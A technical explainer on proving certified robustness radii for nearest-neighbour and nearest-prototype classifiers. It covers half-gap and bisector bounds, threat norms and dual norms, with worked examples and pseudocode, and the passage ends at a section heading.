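# Certified robustness radii for nearest-neighbour and nearest-prototype classifiers from distance gaps

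## What a certified radius promises for a nearest-neighbour decision

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples, measures the distance from a new input to each of them, and gives the input the label of the closest one. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the method in 1951. Part of its appeal is that anyone can see the reason for a decision by looking at the closest example.

As with most classifiers, a small, well-chosen change to the input can flip a nearest-neighbour classifier's decision, here by moving the input closer to an example with a different label. A certified radius is a distance within which no change to a given input can flip the decision, and it comes with a proof. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the proof takes unusually little computation, because the distances that determined the decision also give a lower bound on how far the input must move to change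 it.

### The decision rules

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares an input with a set of labelled points, called reference points. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN) returns the label of the reference point closest to the input. The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) generalises this by returning the label that most of the k closest reference points have.

A nearest-prototype classifier applies the 1-NN rule to a set of prototypes. A training algorithm chooses their positions, so a prototype need not coincide with any training example. Much of the literature calls these methods learning vector quantization (LVQ), after the oldest family. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, point out that using the whole training set as prototypes turns a nearest-prototype classifier into 1-NN, so a radius proved for the nearest-prototype rule also holds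 for 1-NN. The radius does not carry over to votes with k above 1, where changing one neighbour may or may not change the outcome.

Learned prototypes also need much less storage than the full training set. On MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, Voráček and Hein's classifier with 4,000 prototypes labels 97.3% of test images correctly, compared with 96.9% for 1-NN using all 60,000 training images.

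### A small example

An example with four reference points in the plane illustrates nearly everything that follows. The input is (0,0). Points A1 and A2 have label A, and points B1 and B2 have label B.

| Reference point | Coordinates | Label | Euclidean distance from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0, 1) | A | 1 |
| A2 | (1, −2) | A | 2.236 |
| B1 | (4, 0) | B | 4 |
| B2 | (−5, 1) | B | 5.099 |

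The closest point is A1, so 1-NN predicts A. The same-label distance, from the input to the closest reference point with the predicted label, is 1. The other-label distance, from the input to the closest reference point with any other label, is 4. The distance gap is the difference between these distances, which is 3 here. A vote among three neighbours also gives A, by two to one, but a vote among four is a tie.

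### What the attacker may do

An adversarial change alters the input so that the classifier gives it a different label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) describe the usual setting in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, using the example of a stop sign slightly defaced so that a car classifies it as a yield sign. Their attacker knows everything about the classifier, including the training data, but can change only the input. The radii discussed here do not protect against an attacker who can add a point to the stored data.

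How large is a change? The answer depends on the threat norm, the ruler that measures it. Three are common, and the change (0.3, −0.4) has a different size under each:

- The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries: 0.7.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: 0.5.
- The l-infinity norm takes the largest absolute entry: 0.4.

In two dimensions these numbers are close enough that mixing them up does little harm, but in an image they differ so much that a radius quoted without its norm is close to meaningless. For example, changing every pixel of an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, by 0.1 gives a change of size 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1.

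The threat norm can differ from the classifier's distance. For example, a classifier may compare images by Euclidean distance while the attacker is limited in how much each pixel can change. Voráček and Hein work through all nine pairings of the three norms and find that the radius is far harder to compute for some pairings than for others. The small example uses Euclidean distance for both.

### The exact radius, from below and from above

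The decision boundary of a 1-NN classifier is the set of points where two reference points with different labels are equally close and no other reference point is closer. The exact radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that reaches this boundary. Any smaller change does not affect the predicted label.

This quantity has several names in the literature. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, call it the sample margin. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call it the robustness radius, and others call it the minimal adversarial perturbation. The definitions differ only on inputs that the classifier misclassifies. Voráček and Hein set the radius of such an input to zero, as does *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020), whereas Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri measure the distance to the nearest change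 of predicted label, whether or not the input is classified correctly. Average radii may therefore not be comparable between papers that use different conventions.

A certified radius is any number that someone has proved to be no larger than the exact radius. *MACER* (2020), a work on training neural networks for larger radii, defines it as at least zero and at most the exact radius. Zero is therefore always a valid certificate, but a useless one. A small certified radius is not evidence of a fragile decision, because the proof may be weak.

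Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, sort certificates by what they claim:

- An exact certificate gives the largest radius for which the guarantee holds.
- A conservative one gives a radius that is safe but perhaps too small.
- An approximate one gives a radius that is safe with high probability, as when a method estimates it from random samples.

Radii from distance gaps are conservative or exact, depending on how much computation one uses. All of this assumes exact arithmetic, and Jin and colleagues study what goes wrong when a computer rounds.

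An attack, by contrast, searches for a change to the input that flips the label, and the size of any such change is an upper bound on the exact radius. In the example, moving the input straight towards B1, to (1.9, 0), puts it 2.1 from B1, 2.147 from A1 and 2.193 from A2, so the label changes to B. The exact radius is therefore at most 1.9.

The exact radius is below 1.9, because a slightly more careful attack along the same line succeeds just past 1.875. It may be smaller still, since the smallest successful change need not lie on a straight line from the input to a reference point with another label. Earlier work had claimed that it always does, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is false, and that searching only those lines can overestimate the exact radius by an arbitrarily large factor. Half the distance gap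 is a valid certificate here, so the exact radius is known so far to lie between 1.5 and 1.875. The best possible proof and the best possible attack would give bounds that meet at the exact radius.

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, since a better attack may succeed. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, against 49 published defences and measured lower accuracy under attack than originally reported in all but one case. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) recounts this result and adds that accuracy dropped by more than 30 percentage points in eight cases. A correct certificate also rules out attacks that no one has thought to try, because its proof covers every change below the stated size.

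### From one input to a test set

A certified radius applies to a single input. To describe a whole classifier, researchers usually fix a size of input change and report the certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that are labelled correctly and have a certified radius of at least that size.

Both conditions are needed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the true label of the input (0,0) were B, every number in the example would stay the same, and the certificate would guarantee only that the classifier remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

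For plain 1-NN on MNIST, Voráček and Hein report 96.9% accuracy on unaltered images. Certified robust accuracy is 52.1% at an l2 radius of 1.5, 47.3% at 1.58, and 23.7% at 2. A radius of 1.58 is slightly more than an attacker needs to turn two pixels from fully black to fully white. Roughly half of the test images are certified to stay correctly classified under any change of that size, which is respectable for a method not trained to resist attack, but the other half have no such guarantee.

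Those figures rest on exact radii, so they describe the classifier itself. Most certified robust accuracies don't rest on exact radii and can be far too low. Saralajew and colleagues used half the distance gap to certify 34.4% of test images at radius 1.58 for one of their prototype classifiers. Voráček and Hein computed the exact radii for the same classifier and got 67.1%, so the looser proof had understated its robustness by almost half.

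### Where the radius comes from

The radius of a nearest-neighbour decision is computed from the stored points, so it can change even when the input does not. Removing B1 from the example raises the exact radius to 2.5, the distance the input must move before B2 is as close as A1. Keeping B1 and adding another B point at (0, −1.2), perhaps a mislabelled training example, leaves the prediction at A but reduces the exact radius to 0.1.

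The radius also differs from input to input, as Khan and colleagues emphasise. Under the same classifier, an input deep among points of its own label has a large radius, and one near the boundary has a tiny radius. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that, for any fixed k and under mild continuity conditions, the exact radius shrinks towards zero as the training set grows wherever both labels occur with positive probability. This happens because a growing training set eventually includes points of both labels close to every input there. Accuracy in such regions may still be quite high.

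Stored distances limit the attacker because they obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In the example, the direct route from (0,0) to B1 has length 4, while the route through A1 has length 1 + 4.123 = 5.123. Moving the input by 0.5 therefore changes its distance to any reference point by at most 0.5. After such a move, A1 is at most 1.5 away and B1 is at least 3.5 away, so the label does not change.

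Squared Euclidean distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

The same fact can be stated in terms of Lipschitz constants, which will be useful when we turn to neural networks. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between its inputs. The function that triples a number has Lipschitz constant 3, since inputs 2 apart give outputs 6 apart. By the triangle inequality, the distance to a fixed reference point has Lipschitz constant 1, with no need for estimation or training. The constant can be larger for less regular distances. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) lets the distance change shape from one region to another, and the guaranteed radius shrinks by the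 factor that bounds how fast such distances can change as the input moves.

Certificates for neural networks usually start with a bound on the model. A network scores each label and predicts the one with the highest score. If its scores have Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the gap between the two highest scores, divided by L times the square root of 2. With scores of 5 and 2 and L equal to 10, the radius is about 0.21. The constant comes from the network's weights, layer by layer, and the calculation uses no stored examples.

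*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) criticises almost all certified defences for ignoring the structure of the data, and proposes certified regions whose shape depends on selected training points. A data-based radius uses distances to particular stored points, while a model-based radius uses a limit on how fast a network's output can change. This difference is easy to overstate, because a model-based radius also varies with the input, as a result of the varying score gap, and the network's weights were learned from training data.

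Some classifiers first use a network to turn the input into an embedding, a vector of features, and then measure distances between embeddings. A radius computed from those distances applies to changes in the embedding, and extending the guarantee to the original input requires a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

### The steps in order

1. Fix the reference points, the distance and, for a vote, the value of k.
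2. Choose the threat norm and the size of change that matters in the application, before looking at any radii.
3. Compute the distances from the input to the reference points, and note the predicted label, the same-label distance and the other-label distance.
4. Check that the distance obeys the triangle inequality and matches the threat norm. If it does, take half the distance gap as a first certified radius for a 1-NN or nearest-prototype decision. A vote needs its own bound.
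5. If that radius is too small to be useful, or the norms do not match, compute a tighter bound or solve for the exact radius.
6. If the distances are between embeddings, convert the radius into one for the original input.
7. Run an attack as a check. A label change smaller than a certified radius means that the proof or the code contains an error.
8. Repeat over a labelled test set and report the certified robust accuracy, together with the norm and the radius.

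## Computing a radius from half the distance gap

The simplest certified radius for a 1-NN or nearest-prototype decision is half the distance gap:

certified radius = (other-label distance − same-label distance) / 2

For the input (0,0) in the small example, this gives (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5, so no change shorter than 1.5 can turn its label from A to B. The formula works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, provided the same distance measures the attacker's change.

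### The proof

Let x be the input and a the closest reference point with the predicted label. Let s be the same-label distance, t the other-label distance, and d the distance function. An attacker replaces x with a point x′ at distance e from x.

1. The distance to a grows by at most e. By the triangle inequality, d(x′, a) ≤ d(x′, x) + d(x, a) = e + s.
2. The distance to any reference point b with another label shrinks by at most e. The triangle inequality gives d(x, b) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, b). Since d(x, b) is at least t, it follows that d(x′, b) ≥ t − e.
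3. If e is smaller than (t − s) / 2, then s + e is smaller than t − e. So a is closer to x′ than any point with another label is.

The closest reference point to x′ therefore has the predicted label. Another point with that label may now be closer than a, but this doesn't change the decision. Line 2 has to cover every point with a different label, because which of these is closest may change as the input moves.

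The radius is half the gap because a single change can move the input away from a and towards b at once. Each unit of movement can then add one unit to the first distance and subtract one from the second, which closes the gap by two units. Using the full gap would certify a radius of 3 in the small example, where an attack of size 1.9 succeeds.

After a change of size 1.4 in that example, A1 is at most 2.4 away and every B point is at least 2.6 away. For a change of size 1.6, the same two bounds are 2.6 and 2.4, so they no longer guarantee the label, though it may still be safe.

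### The procedure and its cost

In pseudocode, the calculation is:

```
function half_gap(x, reference_points):
    nearest = {}            # smallest distance found for each label
    for each (w, label) in reference_points:
        nearest[label] = min(nearest[label] or infinity, d(x, w))
    predicted = the label with the smallest value in nearest
    s = nearest[predicted]
    t = the smallest value in nearest among all other labels
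    return predicted, (t - s) / 2
```

The loop makes one pass over the reference points, which the classifier needs anyway to assign a label. Computing the certificate then takes one subtraction and one halving. Saralajew and colleagues count this as a single extra floating-point operation, assuming the classifier has already found the closest prototype of each label.

This computation is very fast by the standards of the field. Randomized smoothing certifies a neural network by classifying many noisy copies of an input. The version that Saralajew and colleagues used for comparison takes 100,100 passes through the network, or about 15 seconds, to certify one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Their prototype classifier certifies the whole test set in the same time. However, its certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 was only 38.1%, against about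 73% for smoothing, a figure they read off a published graph. Most of the shortfall comes from the prototype classifier's lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, 48.6% against about 82% for the smoothed network, rather than from the certificate.

A search program that returns only a few nearest neighbours may find only points with the predicted label, in which case the search has to continue until it finds a point with a different label. An approximate search, used to save time, is riskier because it can miss the closest point with another label, which makes both t and the radius too large. Missing the closest point with the predicted label is less serious, since it can only make the radius smaller.

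### Ties, mistakes and training points

If s and t are equal, the formula returns zero. A tie between two points with the same label does not matter.

The proof covers only changes strictly smaller than the radius. A change of exactly that size may move the input to a point where the two labels are equally close, and Voráček and Hein count such a tie as a successful attack. So a certificate against all changes up to and including size ε needs a gap strictly larger than 2ε, and Saralajew and colleagues treat a test input with a gap of exactly 2ε as not certified.

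The pseudocode uses the predicted label, so it can return a positive radius even when the input is misclassified. Voráček and Hein instead measure the gap from the true label and replace negative values with zero, which gives misclassified inputs a radius of zero.

The negative number carries some information. Suppose the closest points with labels A, B and C lie at distances 1, 4 and 6, and the true label is C. The classifier wrongly predicts A and will keep doing so under any change smaller than (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5. The input would have to move by at least (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5 to get the correct label. Saralajew and colleagues define a signed margin that would be −1.5 in this example, and they point out that the difference computed from the true label can be even lower, as it is here.

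If the input is itself a stored training point, its same-label distance is zero and the radius is half the distance to the closest point with another label. For A1 in the small example, that is 4.123 / 2, or about 2.06. This radius is correct, but it is a poor guide to how the classifier treats new inputs, which have no stored copy.

In *Margin Based Feature Selection*, Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby (2004) leave each training point out of the reference set when computing its margin, so that it isn't its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. With A1 left out, the closest A point is A2, at distance 3.162, and the half-gap drops from 2.06 to 0.48. Both are valid radii, 2.06 for the classifier that stores A1 and 0.48 for the one that doesn't. Averaging over training points without leaving each one out will give a far too optimistic estimate of the radius at new points.

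### How the formula began with moving prototypes

The half-gap originated in work on how often a prototype classifier errs on unseen examples, not in work on defending against attackers. In *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* (2002), Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues wanted to bound that error rate. Such bounds usually depend on a margin, a measure of how confidently the classifier decides, and the researchers considered two margins.

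The sample margin is the exact radius, which is how far the input can move before its label changes. The hypothesis margin is how far the prototypes can move before the label of a fixed input changes. Crammer and colleagues measure how far a set of prototypes has moved by the largest distance that any single prototype has moved.

They judged the sample margin the more natural choice but set it aside as hard to compute and numerically unstable. For example, with the input at (−5, 0), an A prototype at (0, 0) and a B prototype at (0.02, 0), the boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes, and the sample margin is 5.01. Moving the B prototype to (0, 0.02), a shift of less than 0.03, makes the boundary a horizontal line just above the input and reduces the sample margin to 0.01. The hypothesis margin is only 0.01 before the move and stays tiny after it. It cannot jump as the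 sample margin does, because shifting the prototypes by some amount changes it by at most that amount.

Crammer and colleagues state that, for Euclidean distance, the hypothesis margin equals half the distance gap and is never larger than the sample margin. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues restate both results for 1-NN and use half the gap to score sets of features. The lower bound on the sample margin is a robustness certificate, although neither paper presents it as one.

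The smallest shift of the prototypes that changes the label is no larger than the smallest change to the input that does so, as a proof in the supplement by Saralajew and colleagues shows. Moving the input by some vector has exactly the same effect on every distance as moving all the prototypes by the opposite vector. So any attack of size e corresponds to a shift of the prototypes by e that also changes the label. The reverse fails because the hypothesis margin lets each prototype move in its own direction, while moving the input is equivalent to moving them all by the same vector.

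In the small example, once each prototype can shift by more than 1.5, A1 and A2 can move straight away from the input and B1 straight towards it, making B1 the closest. The hypothesis margin is therefore exactly 1.5, but an attacker may have to move the input further than that to change the prediction.

This older reading also provides a guarantee about errors in the stored data. Suppose every reference point may be off by up to 0.1, perhaps because a program saved it with low precision. By the triangle inequality, each distance is then off by at most 0.1, so the input in the example can still move by anything less than 1.4 without changing its label. In general, the label stays the same as long as the input's movement and the largest error in a reference point add up to less than half the gap.

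### From Euclidean distance to any seminorm

Saralajew and colleagues turned the 2002 results into an explicit certificate against adversarial changes in 2020, and extended them from Euclidean distance to any distance that comes from a seminorm. A seminorm assigns a size to each vector and has three properties:

- No size is negative.
- Multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its size by the absolute value of that number.
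- The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, which is the triangle inequality again.

The distance between two points is then the size of their difference. Under a norm, only the zero vector has size zero. A seminorm can give size zero to other vectors too, so changing a point in some ways may not move it any distance.

Several classifiers measure distance by multiplying the difference between two points by a matrix learned from data, then taking the Euclidean length of the result. The matrix stretches directions that help to tell the labels apart and shrinks or removes the others. Saralajew and colleagues mention medical work that uses such a matrix to find biomarkers for malignant adrenal tumours. Their theorem certifies all of these classifiers with the same formula. It also covers classifiers in which a prototype is an entire line or plane of points, so that one label has infinitely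 many prototypes. The distance from the input to the closest point on the line or plane then replaces the distance to a single prototype.

However, the certified radius must be interpreted in the seminorm used to compute it. Suppose the matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0. A radius of 1.5 then permits any change to the second coordinate, but only changes smaller than 0.15 to the first. Saralajew and colleagues warn that a classifier with large radii in its own learned distance may look fragile when attacks are measured in one of the usual norms.

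A radius in one of these norms can be converted to the others, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. An l2 radius is also a valid l1 radius, because a vector's l1 norm is never smaller than its l2 norm. An l2 radius divided by the square root of the number of coordinates is a valid l-infinity radius. For MNIST images the divisor is 28, so an l2 radius of 1.5 becomes an l-infinity radius of about 0.054. Saralajew and colleagues concede that radii converted this way are often too weak to be of practical use.

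### The triangle inequality is enough

Their proof adds vectors to prototypes and rescales some of those vectors, so it needs a vector space. The three-line proof above doesn't need one, and is essentially the proof Voráček and Hein gave in 2022 for their Theorem 2.4, which establishes the half-gap radius for any semi-metric.

Voráček and Hein define a semi-metric as a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. Two different points may have distance zero. Many mathematicians call this a pseudometric and use "semi-metric" for distances that may violate the triangle inequality. Voráček and Hein describe the triangle inequality as the only technical requirement of the proof. The proof also uses symmetry, since lines 1 and 2 treat d(x′, x) and d(x, x′) as the same number.

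For a distance that comes from a seminorm, the theorem gives the same radius as before. It also applies to inputs that cannot be added or halved, such as words, because its proof does not need those operations. The distance between two words can be defined as the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, since going from one word to another through a third never takes fewer edits than the shortest route. Suppose that a misspelt word is one edit away from the closest stored word with its predicted label and six edits away from the closest stored word with any other label. The certified radius is half the gap, or 2.5, so no two edits can change the label.

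Voráček and Hein were interested in images. LPIPS measures the visual similarity of two images by comparing the features that a fixed neural network computes from them. It does not come from a seminorm on images, because adding two images is not the same as adding their features. But it is still a semi-metric, so the half-gap certifies a decision directly against changes measured in LPIPS.

### Dissimilarities that break the proof

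Many nearest-neighbour programs use a score that ranks points correctly but violates the triangle inequality. These programs still predict correctly, but a radius computed as half the gap between their scores can be badly wrong.

The most likely source of this error is squared Euclidean distance, which is often used because leaving out the square root saves time and never changes which point is closest. In the small example, the squared distances to A1 and B1 are 1 and 16, and half their difference is 7.5. But an attack that moves the input to (1.9, 0) changes the label, and its size is 1.9, or 3.61 when squared. Both values are below 7.5, so the certificate is false whether 7.5 is taken as a radius or as a squared radius.

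Taking the square root of each distance before subtracting gives the correct radius, (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Taking the root at the end gives √7.5 ≈ 2.74, which is still larger than the successful attack. LPIPS also needs a square root before subtraction, because its formula sums squared differences between features. Voráček and Hein define the distance as the root of that sum.

Squared distances are less of a problem in training. Saralajew and colleagues note that the difference between two squared distances equals the difference between the distances multiplied by their sum. It therefore has the same sign as the difference between the distances, so training that increases it still favours the correct label, although its size can't be used as a radius.

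Another common case is cosine dissimilarity, which equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have a dissimilarity of 1, but each has a dissimilarity of only about 0.293 to a vector halfway between them. Those two values sum to about 0.586, which is less than 1, so cosine dissimilarity violates the triangle inequality.

For example, suppose that the closest A point lies 30 degrees to one side of the input and the closest B point lies 90 degrees to the other side, all in one plane. Their dissimilarities to the input are 0.134 and 1, so the claimed radius, half the difference, is 0.433. Turning the input 30 degrees towards B puts it 60 degrees from each point, which is a tie. The dissimilarity between the original and turned inputs is 0.134, so the claimed radius is more than three times too large.

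Using the angle fixes this, because angles between directions obey the triangle inequality. The half-gap is then (90 − 30) / 2 = 30 degrees, which is exactly the turn that produced the tie. Turning a vector of length 1 by 30 degrees takes a Euclidean change of at least sin 30° = 0.5, and this minimum grows in proportion to the vector's length.

### When the bound is exact

Suppose there are only two reference points, at distances 1 and 4 from the input. The half-gap is 1.5, but the exact radius also depends on where the points are.

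| Placement on a line, with the input at 0 | Point A | Point B | Half-gap | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input between the points | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both points on the same side | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

When the input lies between A and B, every step towards B is also a step away from A. The division by two accounts for both changes, and the bound is exact. When A and B are on the same side of the input, moving towards B also brings the input closer to A until it passes A, so it reaches the boundary only at 2.5. The bound is conservative in this case because it rests on the worst-case assumption that every step towards B also increases the distance to A.

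Voráček and Hein use a same-side placement, with the points at distances 1 and 2, to show that the half-gap can fall short. The exact radius is then 1.5 and the half-gap is 0.5. (Their appendix prints the half-gap as 1, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

Saralajew and colleagues call the half-gap a tight bound, meaning it is exact for at least some inputs. Their proof uses an input that coincides with a prototype, such as A1 in the small example. The midpoint between A1 and B1 is 2.06 from both and further from A2, so it lies on the boundary and the half-gap of 2.06 is exact. They claim the half-gap is exact at any prototype, which is slightly too strong. If the classifier also stored an A point at (2, 0), that point would be only 0.5 from the midpoint, so the midpoint would keep the label A and the exact radius at A1 would be larger than 2.06.

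The half-gap can be much smaller than the exact radius for almost all inputs, even if the two are equal for some. For Voráček and Hein's Euclidean classifier with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST, the half-gap averages 0.39 over the test images, while the exact radius averages 1.99, about five times as much. They trained the prototypes to do well on a tighter bound, which probably exaggerates the difference. This is unlikely to explain all of it, though. Saralajew and colleagues trained their classifier on the distance gap divided by the sum of the two distances, and half-gaps certified little more than half of its robust accuracy.

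The norm also matters a great deal. When both the classifier's distance and the attacker's change are measured in the l-infinity norm, Voráček and Hein report an average half-gap of 0.3545, and their best lower bound raises it only to 0.3616. A tighter bound could add little, since at radius 0.3 their best bound already certifies 78.68% of test images and only 78.86% are still classified correctly under their attacks.

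The half-gap uses the distances from the input to A and to B, but not the distance between A and B, which the table lists as 5 in the first placement and 3 in the second. For Euclidean distance, the bisector bound also uses this third distance, so it can give the two placements different radii.

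## Tighter radii from the boundary between two points

Under Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two reference points a and b form a hyperplane halfway between them, called their bisector (a line in two dimensions). Suppose a has the predicted label and b has a different one. To make b as close as a, an attacker must move the input at least the distance from the input to the bisector. This distance depends on how far apart a and b are, which the half-gap does not account for.

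### The distance to the bisector

Let d_a and d_b be the distances from the input x to a and b, and let δ be the change the attacker adds to x. The dot product u·v of two vectors u and v is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

1. The squared distance from the changed input to a is d_a² + 2δ·(x − a) + ‖δ‖².
2. The squared distance from the changed input to b is d_b² + 2δ·(x − b) + ‖δ‖².
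3. Subtracting the first from the second cancels ‖δ‖² and leaves d_b² − d_a² − 2δ·(b − a).

So b is at least as close as a exactly when δ·(b − a) is at least (d_b² − d_a²) / 2. Among changes of a given length, the one that points in the direction from a to b has the largest dot product with b − a, equal to its length times ‖a − b‖. The smallest change that reaches the bisector therefore has length

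bisector distance = (d_b² − d_a²) / (2‖a − b‖)

For A1 and B1 in the small example, b − a is (4, −1), which has length 4.123. The bisector distance is (16 − 1) / (2 × 4.123) = 1.819, compared with a half-gap of 1.5.

Half the difference between the squared distances is 7.5 here, the same value that gave a false certificate when squared distances were used in place of distances in the half-gap formula. Dividing it by ‖a − b‖ gives a correct radius.

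### Why it is never smaller than the half-gap

Since d_b² − d_a² equals (d_b − d_a)(d_b + d_a), the formula splits into two factors:

bisector distance = (d_b − d_a) / 2 × (d_a + d_b) / ‖a − b‖

The first factor is the half-gap for this pair. The second is at least 1, because the distance from a to b is never greater than the sum of their distances from the input. It equals 1 only when the input lies on the line segment between a and b. In the example, the second factor is 5 / 4.123 = 1.213, so the radius is 1.5 × 1.213 = 1.819.

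The second factor is large when a and b are close together compared with their distances from the input. For example, if the input is 6 from a and 6.5 from b, and a and b are 4 apart, the half-gap is 0.25 and the bisector distance is 0.78. The bisector distance is at most half the sum of d_a and d_b, and it reaches this maximum when a lies on the segment from the input to b.

This larger radius is also more sensitive to errors in the stored points. In the earlier example of two prototypes 0.02 apart, the bisector distance equals the exact radius, so it too drops from 5.01 to 0.01 when one prototype moves by less than 0.03. The half-gap drops only from 0.01 to almost zero. If the stored coordinates are uncertain, the half-gap has a simple correction, but the bisector distance needs a more careful one.

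### Attackers measured in other norms

The classifier's distance determines where the bisector is, and the threat norm determines how large a change must be to reach it. The condition δ·(b − a) ≥ (d_b² − d_a²) / 2 is the same for every threat norm, but the largest dot product that a change of a given size can produce depends on the norm.

The dual norm answers exactly this question. The dual norm of a vector v is the largest value that δ·v can take when δ has size at most 1 in the threat norm. For the three common threat norms:

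- An l1 attacker has a total budget to divide among the coordinates, and gains most by spending all of it on the coordinate where v is largest in absolute value. The dual norm is l-infinity.
- An l2 attacker gains most by moving in the direction of v. The dual norm is l2 again.
- An l-infinity attacker can change every coordinate by the full amount, so the contributions of all coordinates add up. The dual norm is l1.

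The general formula therefore has the dual norm of b − a in the denominator. Voráček and Hein derive it from Hölder's inequality, by which a dot product is at most the norm of one vector times the dual norm of the other. The distances in the numerator remain Euclidean because the classifier still decides by Euclidean distance.

| Threat norm | Dual norm | Dual norm of (4, −1) | Distance to the bisector of A1 and B1 | Smallest change that reaches it |
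|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | l-infinity | 4 | 1.875 | (1.875, 0) |
| l2 | l2 | 4.123 | 1.819 | (1.765, −0.441) |
| l-infinity | l1 | 5 | 1.5 | (1.5, −1.5) |

That the l-infinity value equals the Euclidean half-gap of 1.5 is a coincidence.

A likely programming error is to put the threat norm in the denominator instead of its dual. Tests with an l2 attacker will not reveal this, since l2 is its own dual. For the l-infinity attacker in the table, the error would give a radius of 15 / 8 = 1.875 instead of 1.5. It can be much worse for images. If two prototypes differ by the same amount in each of 200 pixels, the l1 norm of their difference is 200 times its l-infinity norm, and the claimed radius is 200 times too large.

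The derivation works for any norm whose dual is known, as Voráček and Hein point out. Suppose the first coordinate comes from a sensor whose error can be twice as large as the error in the second coordinate. A suitable threat norm is the larger of |δ₁| / 2 and |δ₂|, and its dual norm is 2|v₁| + |v₂|. The dual norm of the difference between A1 and B1 is 9, so the radius is 15 / 18 = 0.833. The first coordinate can then change by less than 1.667 and the second by less than 0.833.

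### Combining the pairs

A classifier has many pairs of reference points, and the bisector distance for a single pair is not yet a certificate. The four pairs in the small example have these bisector distances in l2:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.819 | 2.5 |
| A2 | 1.525 | 1.565 |
| Largest in the column | 1.819 | 2.5 |

To make B1 the closest point, the attacker must bring the input closer to B1 than to A1 and also closer to B1 than to A2. The change must cross both bisectors, so it is at least as long as the larger of the two distances, 1.819. The same argument gives 2.5 for B2. The attacker is free to choose between B1 and B2, so only the smaller of these results is safe to certify. The bisector bound is therefore 1.819. Wang and colleagues derived this bound for l2 in 2019:

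bisector bound = smallest over other-label points b of (largest over same-label points a of the bisector distance)

If a same-label point is further from the input than b, its bisector distance comes out negative, and it counts as zero.

Swapping the same-label and other-label sets can give a false certificate. Suppose only A1, B1 and B2 are stored. Taking the largest value over other-label points and then the smallest over same-label points gives 2.5, but a change of 1.819 reaches the bisector of A1 and B1. Voráček and Hein print this swapped version once, in their discussion of efficient computation, but their lemma and conference slides have the correct order.

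### Keeping the cost low

Computing the full bound requires every pair of one prototype from the predicted class and one from another class. Voráček and Hein's MNIST classifier has 400 prototypes for each of ten digits, so there are 400 × 3,600 = 1.44 million pairs per image. For 1-NN with all 60,000 training images, there are about 324 million. Wang and colleagues needed 102 seconds to compute this bound for 100 MNIST images, while their exact method took only 178 seconds.

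A cheaper version uses only the closest same-label point, a*, and takes the smallest bisector distance over the other-label points:

```
function bisector_bound(x, reference_points, dual_norm):
    a = the reference point closest to x
    radius = infinity
    for each reference point b with a different label from a:
        if b and a coincide: return 0
        r = (||x - b||^2 - ||x - a||^2) / (2 * dual_norm(b - a))
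        radius = min(radius, r)
    return radius
```

This is still a valid certificate, because the attacker has to cross the bisector of a* and b regardless of the other same-label points. The computation now grows with the number of reference points instead of the number of pairs. When the threat norm is l2, the result is still at least as large as the half-gap, because for every b the bisector distance is at least (d_b − s) / 2, where s is the same-label distance, and d_b is never smaller than the other-label distance.

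The shortcut can give a radius much smaller than the exact one when another same-label point lies between the input and the other-label point. For example, take a line with the input at 0, A points at −1 and 1.5, and a B point at 4. The closest A point gives a radius of 1.5. The A point at 1.5 gives 2.75, which is the exact radius, because the input keeps its label until it passes the midpoint between 1.5 and 4. Checking a few nearby same-label points is a reasonable compromise. Wang and colleagues use eight when they rule out other-label points in their exact search.

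Checking only the closest other-label point is not safe, because a farther one can set the radius. Suppose the input is at 0, with an A point at 1 and B points at 3 and −3.5. The B point at 3 is closer to the input, and its bisector with A is at 2. The bisector between A and the B point at −3.5 is at −1.25, so the exact radius is 1.25. A program that checks only the closest B point returns a radius of 2, which is too large.

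The program can still avoid checking every other-label point. For an l2 attacker, it can go through these points in order of distance and stop when the next one is at least s + 2r away, where r is the smallest bisector distance found so far, because any remaining point has a bisector distance of at least r. In this example, the first B point gives r = 2, so the search must continue out to a distance of 5. The second reduces r to 1.25, so the search can stop at 3.5.

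### Checking whether the bound is exact

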